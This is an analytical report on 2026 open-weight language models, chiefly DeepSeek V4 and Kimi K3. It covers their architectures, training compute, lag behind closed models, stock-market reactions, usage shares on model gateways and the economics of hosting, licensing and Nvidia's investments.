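V4 comes in two sizes. According to the paper *DeepSeek-V4*, V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and V4 Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Both accept texts of up to a million tokens, about 750,000 words.

V4 makes attention more efficient on long texts by merging the stored entries of neighbouring tokens in two ways. Compressed sparse attention merges small groups, then uses only the merged entries most relevant to the new token. It also keeps separate entries for the most recent tokens to preserve nearby detail. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger groups, leaving few enough entries for the model to use them all. If the first method merged four tokens at a time, a million tokens would leave 250,000 entries to select from. If the second merged a hundred at a time, the model would use all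 10,000 resulting entries.

DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory that V3.2 needed. For V4 Flash, it estimates 10% and 7%. In V3's layout, the stored entries for a million tokens would take about 70 gigabytes. Reducing that to about 7 gigabytes would let the same chips hold about ten times as many long documents at once.

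The saving depends on the length of the context. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V3 has 37 billion, so on a short question V4 Pro does about a third more arithmetic per token than V3. The new attention mechanism mainly benefits agents that build up a long record of their work and people who load whole collections of documents.

DeepSeek also changed how V4's layers pass information to each other. In most networks each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads. An earlier technique called hyper-connections keeps several parallel copies of that total and lets the network mix them. If *X* is the set of copies, each layer computes

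*X*_next = *B X* + *C F*(*A X*),

where *F* is the layer itself, *A* combines the copies into its input, *C* distributes its output among them, and *B* mixes the old copies. If *B* makes the numbers even slightly larger, the effect multiplies: a factor of 1.1 per layer becomes about 300 after 60 layers. DeepSeek found that training with many such layers often became unstable. V4 therefore requires every number in *B* to be at least zero and every row and column to sum to one. A matrix like that can't amplify the copies, however many layers apply one. To produce it, the software makes all the numbers in a matrix positive and then rescales its columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

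DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3 took sixteen months earlier. If training compute at the frontier grew fourfold a year, it rose more than sixfold over the same period, so DeepSeek needed better methods just to avoid falling further behind.

### "Already priced in"

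V4 Pro was about as good as other Chinese open models. DeepSeek puts it level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on public tests of agent work. On reasoning, DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro does better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek bases its estimate of a three- to six-month lag on the reasoning results alone.

On 27 April Reuters described the market response to DeepSeek V4 as subdued, in a story carried by the Deccan Herald. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that companies and academics had already widely explored such advances in architecture and efficiency, and that investors expected new competitors. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura China Advisors said that the "wow factor" belonged to the previous year and was "already priced in". He thought V4's ability to run well on Huawei's chips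 mattered more, because China might then need fewer American ones.

"Priced in" could mean that investors expected Chinese laboratories to keep finding cheaper methods, as those laboratories had done throughout 2025. It could also mean that investors no longer believed cheaper methods reduce demand for chips, since spending on data centres had kept rising after R1. In that case, even a complete surprise from DeepSeek would not have affected Nvidia's share price. The analysts' comments support the first reading, but the muted market response is consistent with both.

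### Three readings from the Council on Foreign Relations

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) collects the views of three fellows at the American think tank. Chris McGuire argues that V4 shows the United States is maintaining its lead of about seven months and that export controls are working. He notes that V4 Pro costs more than Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1. He adds that DeepSeek admits it lacks the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers, and argues that a low price is irrelevant if the company cannot deliver the model.

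In his last point, McGuire overlooks the published weights, which let anyone with enough chips serve V4 without waiting for DeepSeek. His case for export controls is also awkward because he cites American officials who say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If they are right, the controls failed to stop the training run, though they may still have limited its size and left DeepSeek short of chips to serve its customers.

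Michael Horowitz argues that countries gain power from AI by putting it to use, so rank is the wrong measure. He thinks a good-enough model can spread quickly when it is open and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. His argument is about what V4 may do over several years, so the muted response in its first week is little evidence against it.

Jessica Brandt attributes part of V4's ability to distillation from American models. The White House had accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation the day before the release. In February, Anthropic had complained of more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Horowitz blames DeepSeek for all of them, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes the complaint as covering DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with about 3.4 million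 exchanges attributed to Moonshot. No court has ruled on the accusations.

Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, also explains why copying a teacher's answers works badly on long tasks. Suppose a student departs from what its teacher would have done with probability ε at each step. Over *T* steps, the chance of at least one departure is

1 − (1 − ε)^*T*.

If a student model has a 1% chance of leaving its teacher's path at each step, the chance that it has done so is about 10% after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. The student has not learned how to recover when this happens. Reinforcement learning can teach it to, as can the on-policy distillation that DeepSeek used for V4. Outputs collected from Claude could have helped V4, but they are unlikely to account for most of its skill at long tasks. Distilling Claude also doesn't easily explain why K3 impressed people more than V4,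 since Anthropic accused both developers of doing it.

### Kimi K3 joins the leaders

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, more than twice as many as V4 Pro uses. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts Moonshot's reasons for building such a large model. Moonshot thought that open developers had improved the later stages of training and lengthened their models' reasoning, but that most still built models of about a trillion parameters. It believed that if this continued, open models would become more alike and fall further behind closed ones. Moonshot cited V4 as an example of work that put more emphasis on making models cheaper to use, and argued for scaling up the initial training as well.

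K3 scored well on its first day. On the comparison site Arena, developers judging anonymous answers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 was the first open model to beat every closed one on that leaderboard. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

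Moonshot compared the models on nine coding tests. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on seven, Fable 5 on three, and Claude Opus 4.8 on all nine. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card also gives reasons to discount the comparison. K3 ran several of the tests in Moonshot's own software, and Fable 5 switched to a fallback mode 35% of the time on the longest coding tasks, which may have lowered its score. K3 was weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where it scored 43.5% without tools, compared with 49.8% for Opus 4.8 and 53.3% for Fable 5. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and is noticeably less pleasant to use.

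R1 had cost a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for o1, but Moonshot priced K3 close to the American models. Taboga compares the models' prices and speeds, and the cost of running each one through the full Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of the full index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 73 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | 58 | $3,753 |
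| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | 52 | $640 |

K3's price per token is half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but finishing the index with it cost only 29% less, because K3 generated about 130 million tokens, twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest of the six models. K3 may cost less for coding than the table suggests. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens but only $0.30 per million for text that it has recently processed and stored, and it says such text makes up more than 90% of input in coding work. At 90%, input costs an average of $0.57 per million tokens.

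The pause in subscriptions was short, but it came when interest was highest. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), and other companies could then host the model themselves. Few people could run it at home, because the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 linked chips.

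### What changed between K2 and K3

Like V4, K3 reduces the computation that attention requires on long texts, but it uses a different method. In 69 of its 93 layers, it uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the computation per token in these layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. The summary's contents fade over time, which lets the model track word order without numbering the tokens. Because a fixed-size summary loses detail, the other 24 layers use a form of MLA, DeepSeek's compressed attention, which can use information from any earlier token.

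*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Moonshot had already used this mixture in a model one fifty-eighth the size. Among the seven designs from 2026 that the paper examined, the median share of layers with full attention was a quarter, about the same as in K3.

Moonshot also replaced the running total between layers. With *attention residuals*, a layer can assign learned weights to the outputs of earlier parts of the network, so early information doesn't have to persist through dozens of additions. Giving every layer access to every earlier one would have taken too many computing resources, so Moonshot divided the 93 layers into eight blocks, and layers draw on whole blocks and on the original text input. DeepSeek and Moonshot had identified the same weakness within a few months of each other and fixed it differently.

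The experts hold 2.7 trillion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 compresses a token's representation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to an expert, so each expert needs three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. There are 896 experts in each of 92 layers. A token uses 16 experts per layer, twice as many as in V3, but because of the compression the chips exchange no more numbers than V3's did.

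K3 uses one expert in 56, compared with one in 48 for K2 and one in 32 for V3. With so many experts, it is harder to keep them all equally busy. V3's fixed bias adjustments lagged behind sudden changes in demand. K3's software calculates the right bias directly from all the tokens' scores for each expert.

#### More compute or better methods

The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that the new architecture, training recipe and data together produced a gain of about 2.5-fold over K2. Moonshot took a year to achieve that gain, which is well below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold annual progress, though that guess has a wide range and also counts improvements in reasoning training.

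Extra compute probably contributed more to K3 than the new methods did. K3 has 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2, so training it on the same 15.5 trillion tokens would have taken 3.2 times the compute. Effective compute would then have risen eightfold, with the extra compute accounting for 56% of the rise on a log scale. If Moonshot instead used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, the run took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times as much as K2's. In that case effective compute rose seventeenfold, and the extra compute accounts for 68% of the rise on the same scale.

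Moonshot also spent heavily on reinforcement learning. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine specialised teacher models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, which Moonshot distilled into a single model. Moonshot also created 51.2 million isolated virtual computers to train and test agents. Further training of this kind can still improve a finished model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor of the same size, scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial qualifications.

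In one of Moonshot's tests, K3 also cut the running time of software for DeepSeek's own attention method by 55%. An early version of K3 had done most of the team's work on such low-level code, so Moonshot benefited from the model before releasing it, although rivals with the weights can now use it the same way.

By November, four months after K3's launch, another developer had adopted the model's main architectural ideas. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters that uses both Kimi Delta Attention and attention residuals. Its 48 layers have the same three-to-one mixture as K3's, but it balances its experts with DeepSeek's older method.

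### Who lost money when K3 arrived

Taboga compares share prices around the releases of R1 and K3. The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most.

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chipmakers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
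| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga interprets R1 as news about the cost of making AI, and therefore about demand for chips, but K3 as news that one more company could supply a model near the frontier at roughly the going price. That hurt Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model, and MiniMax, because both depend heavily on selling access to models. Alibaba and Tencent also publish good open models, but they have cloud services, apps and customers that K3 did not threaten.

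This account fits July well, but the contrast with January 2025 is weaker than it looks. Zhipu and MiniMax were not yet listed when R1 came out, so nobody knows how far their shares would have fallen. Gains on Alibaba's stake in Moonshot may also have offset losses elsewhere.

Taboga warns against attributing any of the changes to the releases. The July window also included company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The chipmakers' losses are especially hard to attribute to K3, which needs a lot of hardware to train and run. Investors might have feared that a new competitor would cut the revenue American laboratories use to buy chips, but the simpler explanation is that chip stocks were already falling. Zhipu's 35% change is much harder to explain by general market news.

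Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion in a Hong Kong share sale, about a hundred times its annualized revenue in June. This suggests that a strong open release can impress investors long before it makes much money, although Moonshot had already been raising money on the strength of earlier models.

### How far behind the open models were

The difference between V4's reception and K3's could reflect how close each came to the best closed models. Several groups measured that gap in 2026, usually by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases.

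| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April | V4 Pro and the frontier, in reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, April | V4 Pro and the frontier, on a suite of benchmarks | about 8 months |
| UK AISI, July | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and older closed models, in cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average from January 2026 | best open and best closed models, on a benchmark index | 4 months |

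The second estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The third is from its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Import AI (2026), UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and that V4 Pro fell between Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). These comparisons measure the gap between the United States and China as well as the gap between closed and open models, because the strongest Chinese models were open and the strongest American ones were closed.

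K3 was not yet available to download when UK AISI made its estimate. Artificial Analysis found it comparable to Opus 4.8 and to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had announced in April, so K3 was about three months behind on general tests. The lead shrank less in hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 before its weights were released and found it significantly below the newest frontier models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. K3 therefore closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models, although the later steps are harder.

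The Decoder reports that Chinese models have improved steadily on CAISI's cyber tests since early 2025 but have not caught up with American ones. A reasonable estimate of their lag in mid-2026 is therefore three or four months on general benchmarks and longer on hacking. The lag also changes abruptly with each release. A few days after K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which passed K3 and took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

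### Why K3 drew more attention than V4

V4 and K3 differed in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. The comparison can still rule out some simple explanations, with R1 as a third case. Any feature V4 had was not enough by itself to draw a strong response, and any feature K3 lacked was not necessary for one.

| | R1 | V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing among open models | clearly first | level with two others | clearly first |
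| Distance from the best closed models | about level with o1 in mathematics and code | 3 to 8 months | about 3 months |
| Price | a twenty-seventh of o1's | at most a quarter of American rivals' | half of GPT-5.6 Sol's |
| Main efficiency claim | base model trained for $5.6 million | 27% of the computation on very long texts | 2.5-fold better scaling than K2 |
| Developer | little known | famous | well known among developers |

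Price is the weakest explanation for the difference in response. V4 was cheaper relative to American models than K3 was, but it got the weaker response. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) points out that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in Arena's text comparison. Price was therefore still part of K3's appeal, but GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5 were several times cheaper than K3.

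Efficiency alone was not enough to draw a strong response either. V4's savings were large, well documented and free for anyone to use, yet they interested mainly specialists. This is probably because they apply to long texts on a model that already requires large servers, which is less exciting than V3's low training cost, which had unsettled investors in chipmakers. Users could see that K3 was a better model, but not the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that helped Moonshot build it.

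DeepSeek's fame may explain some of V4's poor reception. The company had surprised the world once, and people had waited more than a year for it to do so again. Moonshot had a lower standard to meet, but K2 had already made it well known among developers a year earlier, so a firm did not have to be unknown to get a strong response.

The timing of the two releases probably affected share prices more than anything else about them. V4 arrived when investors were optimistic about AI, and K3 when they were already selling. V4 also had stronger American competition, since it came out in the same month as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both clear advances on earlier models. K3 reached third place shortly before Opus 5 was released, and would have received less coverage if it had come out two weeks later. But timing can't explain why developers preferred K3's work in a blind comparison. The rush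 of subscribers is weaker evidence of a difference between the models, because a pause in new subscriptions depends on capacity as well as demand, and DeepSeek was short of chips too.

Closeness to the frontier could explain the reactions to all three models. Axios reports that American officials and companies had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 was closer than they expected, while V4 was roughly where they expected. But R1 and K3 were also far better than the other open models of their time, and V4 was not. Zhipu's losses suggest that this lead over other open models mattered to investors, because K3 replaced GLM-5.2 as the best free model. Separating the two explanations would require a release that clearly beats every other open model but remains well behind the closed ones.

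## Mid to late 2026: who uses open-weight models and who earns from them

DeepSeek V4 drew little attention in April 2026, but by July its smaller version, V4 Flash, was the most used model on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that lets software companies send requests to many developers' models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts V4 Flash's share at nearly a fifth of the tokens that passed through the gateway that month. Kimi K3, which had drawn far more attention, ranked eighth at the end of July. Anthropic's closed models accounted for 65% of spending on the gateway, with 30% of the tokens.

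DeepSeek also did well on OpenRouter, a similar but much larger marketplace. *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), puts DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens at 17% in March, when MiniMax overtook it, and at 65% in November. Meta's Llama models had fallen from a third of open-weight use to less than 0.1%.

Models lose popularity quickly on OpenRouter. In November, 84% of its tokens went to models less than three months old, and DeepSeek stayed ahead by replacing V4 Flash with newer versions. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a line of code. Its data does not cover models that companies run on their own servers, such as a copy of Qwen downloaded two years ago and still in use.

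### How widely businesses use open models

RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in mid-2026. The 63% looks like a one-week peak among American companies. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a short item on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Chinese models briefly reached 63% of the tokens American companies sent through OpenRouter in the first week of July, then fell to about 58%. Wallstreetcn's figures are for Chinese models, so they leave out American open models such as gpt-oss and would include any closed Chinese ones.

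OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers all users of the platform. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, because the site is designed for switching between models. Its data also exclude developers' own programming interfaces, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Many open models run on private servers, so the data undercount open models too, but the missing sales by OpenAI, Anthropic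 and Google are probably much larger.

Token totals are also a poor measure of the number of customers. OpenRouter classifies customers' access keys by how they behave, and in October the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. An agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step. By November agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests, so a modest number of companies with busy agents can change the token shares substantially.

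By mid-2026, a small minority of businesses was sending a great deal of text to open models. In June, open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from Ramp, which manages companies' expenses. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, 6.1% paid in July for a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, compared with 43.5% for Anthropic and 39.7% for OpenAI.

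### What companies say about their trials

The executives interviewed for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) were mostly still experimenting with these models. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC said open models were one of the top three subjects his clients raised, because their token bills had risen sharply, but he did not see use "at scale". Fitz Nowlan's company, SmartBear, had spent a year and a half exploring what AI could do for its software without worrying much about cost. It was now checking which requests a cheaper model could handle.

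Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said interest in open-weight models comes mainly from regulated businesses that must keep data on their own machines and from companies with enough traffic for the cost of each request to matter. A company with few users has little to gain, since choosing, testing and hosting an open model costs money before it saves any. Buyers also have to test the model thoroughly because they cannot inspect its training data.

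The Chinese origin of the best models worries some buyers more than others. Harman Kaur, the technology chief of the security company Tanium, said Chinese models tend to perform better but was unsure whether to offer them to customers. Tanium was testing Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and found that it matched closed models on some tasks. Nowlan was less concerned, because he doubted that political bias would affect routine technical work. Given concerns like Kaur's, Inkling may find customers without being the best open model, as gpt-oss did. But Nolan writes that recent American releases have generally not matched K3's size or its appeal to developers.

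Two companies have gone well beyond trials. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a model for reviewing documents, work it had previously given to Anthropic's Claude. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, had previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and says Tenet beats both K3 and the leading American models on complex legal tasks. In cases like these, a closed developer can lose a customer without the open developer gaining one. Anthropic lost the document reviews, for example, but Alibaba may have earned nothing from them.

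### A fifth of the tokens and a twenty-fifth of the revenue

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) states in the present tense that open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue, and places these figures beside usage data from June 2026. The figures match the averages that Nagle and Yue calculated for OpenRouter between May and September 2025, and they were badly out of date by the summer of 2026.

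Nagle and Yue had no company's accounts, so they estimated each model's daily revenue by multiplying its input tokens by the input price and its output tokens by the output price, then adding the two. When several companies hosted the same open model, the researchers used the lowest price, reasoning that customers can always choose it. Some customers pay more, so this understates the revenue from open models. Nagle and Yue report that using the median price gives similar results, because prices for the same model varied little in 2025 compared with the price gap between open and closed models.

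By this method, open models averaged 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue. In the week of 14 September 2025, the ten largest developers earned about $4.2 million through OpenRouter from their closed models and $142,000 from their open ones. Anthropic alone earned $2.7 million, while DeepSeek, the leading open developer, earned $76,000.

The difference between the two percentages comes entirely from price. If open models have a share *s* of the tokens, and a closed token costs *k* times as much as an open one, then

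open share of revenue = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

If *s* is 0.207 and *k* is 6, the result is 4.2%. The same formula gives the price ratio for later data, including the June figures in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

| Data | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
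| Nagle and Yue, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% | about 10 |

The Vercel rows are conservative because they are based on list prices for all use and include only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway then jumped to 56% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

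Open models' share of spending on OpenRouter grew about sixfold in a little over a year, even though closed models still cost many times more per token. Part of the growth came from better, more expensive open models. On Vercel's gateway, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of July's increase in open-weight spending. The change on OpenRouter was larger in coding, where customers spend heavily. The combined share of coding spending going to Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek rose from 4% to 34% in a year, while Anthropic's share fell from 76% in January to 39% in November.

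Nagle and Yue also estimated the savings if every customer using a closed model switched to an open one wherever the open model was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Average prices would fall by over 70%, which they extrapolate to $24.8 billion in savings across the whole market in 2025. They list trust, the cost of switching and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons customers stayed with closed models.

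This estimate treats two models with equal scores as interchangeable, which is doubtful when Moonshot itself concedes that K3 is less pleasant to use than its best rivals. The later rise in open models' share suggests that some customers were slow to switch. But most spending stayed with closed models even on gateways where switching takes one line of code, so the customers who stayed were probably paying for something that benchmarks don't measure.

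### Who keeps the money when the weights are free

*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists three ways closed developers earn money: fees per token, subscriptions to their own apps, and charges for customising models. A developer that publishes its weights can still sell subscriptions, but other companies can compete with it for token fees and customisation. In 2025, only OpenAI and Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, while 16 companies on OpenRouter sold access to DeepSeek V3.

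Fifty companies were selling DeepSeek's most popular model, V4.1 Flash 1017, by late 2026. According to 爱范儿, their prices ranged from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, a 17-fold difference for the same weights, although with that many sellers we would expect the price to settle near the cost of running the model. OpenRouter attributes the difference to hosts' speed, reliability and how much repeated text they can reuse. Some hosts also promise to keep no customer data, and accounts that require this made up 22% of all spending on OpenRouter, up from 9% a year earlier. A host that offers something others do not can charge more than its costs, even though it paid nothing for the model.

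Another reason, Lambert argues, is that scarce chips keep hosting margins high even for open models. A host that undercuts the others needs spare machines to serve the customers it wins, and it cannot get them in a shortage. This fits a report, relayed by Nolan, that DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, although anyone with enough chips could sell the same models. DeepSeek's efficiency probably helped too. On its servers, agents reused stored text for 99% of their input, the highest rate among the hosts that OpenRouter compared.

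The margin also makes open-weight prices a less reliable measure of technical progress, which is how *The Price of Progress* uses them. If hosts can charge several times their costs, a price may fall because margins shrink, or it may stay high even though the model has become cheaper to run.

DeepSeek took in 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in those seven months, about ten times its revenue for all of 2025. It lost 715 million yuan despite a good gross margin, which leaves out the cost of training the next model.

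Moonshot was in a weaker position because it ran out of capacity. It stopped taking new subscribers in July, and once the weights were out, other hosts could serve those customers on their own machines. If a customer spends $100 on K3 and Moonshot serves the requests at DeepSeek's margin, Moonshot has about $83 left for staff and training. If another company serves them and owes Moonshot nothing, Moonshot gets only the chance that the customer will think of Kimi next time. Moonshot wants up to 30% of such sales from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which in this example would give it as much as $30 without using its own chips.

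At those rates, outside hosts would have to sell 2.8 times as much K3 as Moonshot could sell itself before their payments matched what it would earn from its own sales. But this comparison applies only to customers Moonshot can serve. When it has to turn customers away, the $30 is money it would not otherwise earn, and the host keeps $70 towards its costs and profit.

The marketplace earns a fee whichever host a customer uses. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter charges a flat fee of about 5%, which implies that customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it. Its income per token had fallen by around 60% as customers moved to cheaper models. Like a host, OpenRouter needs volume to grow to make up for lower prices.

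### Charging for a free model

Moonshot's request for a share of sales comes with a licence for K3 that RedMonk describes as more restrictive than K2's. Alibaba likewise put the larger version of Qwen3.8-Max under a commercially restrictive licence, but released a 27-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0. Both companies followed Meta's 2023 approach to cloud companies, but they depend on the money much more than Meta did.

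Such payments are hard to enforce. Moonshot's talks with the American cloud companies were at an early stage in late August, and the two sides had not agreed on how to split revenue, who could see customers' data, or how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. RedMonk adds that courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights. If it does not, a host that never signed a contract might owe nothing. Microsoft and Amazon have reputations to protect and would probably rather sign than fight, but a small host abroad could risk not paying.

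A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights. RedMonk finds that Chinese companies typically publish them 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. It attributes the delays mainly to commercial motives and thinks they are getting longer. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launch. Until then, anyone who wanted K3 had to buy it from Moonshot, and on Vercel's gateway its daily use tripled between launch week and the last week of July.

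If a model has about three months before customers move to something newer, 11 days is about 12% of its useful life. Moonshot could not take full advantage of those 11 days because it stopped accepting new subscribers after four. A longer delay would have brought in more money only if Moonshot had more chips, and it would have reduced the goodwill gained from open release.

Open-weight developers have so far received more money from investors than from licences. In August DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion, about 600 times its annualized revenue. Investors at that price are betting on future models and income, and DeepSeek's fame, which rests largely on its open releases, must account for some of the valuation. Developers can fund open releases this way only while investors are willing to keep paying. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in late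 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon can sell access to models that others have paid to train, so its interests differ from those of the developers.

### Nvidia gains from almost any outcome

Nvidia makes money whichever developer or host succeeds, as long as they use its chips. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year. Paid spending on the platform rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026, even though the average price per token fell by 84%. Nvidia needs spending to grow as prices fall, but some of this growth came from OpenRouter's own rapid expansion, and spending there had lagged behind use since early October.

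Nvidia should also do better in a market with many hosts than in one with a few very large ones. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which a small host is much less likely to do. If a popular model is available only from a company with its own chips, Nvidia may earn nothing from its use.

Nvidia therefore spends money to make open models better. Its Nemotron 3 family comes in three sizes. In its announcement, Nvidia describes the smallest, Nano, as a 30-billion-parameter model that uses up to 3 billion parameters at a time. Navin Chaddha of the investment firm Mayfield said in the same announcement that Nemotron would help founders "tap into NVIDIA's massive installed base". In March 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral and Cursor, to develop open frontier models on Nvidia's cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight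 AI labs together* reports that the first project was a base model built with Mistral, and that the work would feed into Nemotron 4.

Nvidia's largest known payment for this purpose went to Poolside, a start-up that built coding models. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* reports that Nvidia licensed the system Poolside used to make its models and hired 109 of Poolside's staff. The licence is not exclusive, so Poolside can also license the system to others. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* reports that Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025, licensing its technology and hiring its founder without buying the company.

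In its letter about the deal, Poolside explains why it stopped building frontier models. At the end of 2025, the small developer of open models had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or $50,000 a chip. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Nvidia, which had already committed up to $1 billion to Poolside, then paid three times the price of the cluster for Poolside's methods and some of its engineers.

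The $6 billion was less than six days' sales for Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion. Better open models would cover the licence cost if they raised a year's revenue by 1.6%, before the expense of making the extra chips. In August Fortune also carried reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed restrictions on open models.

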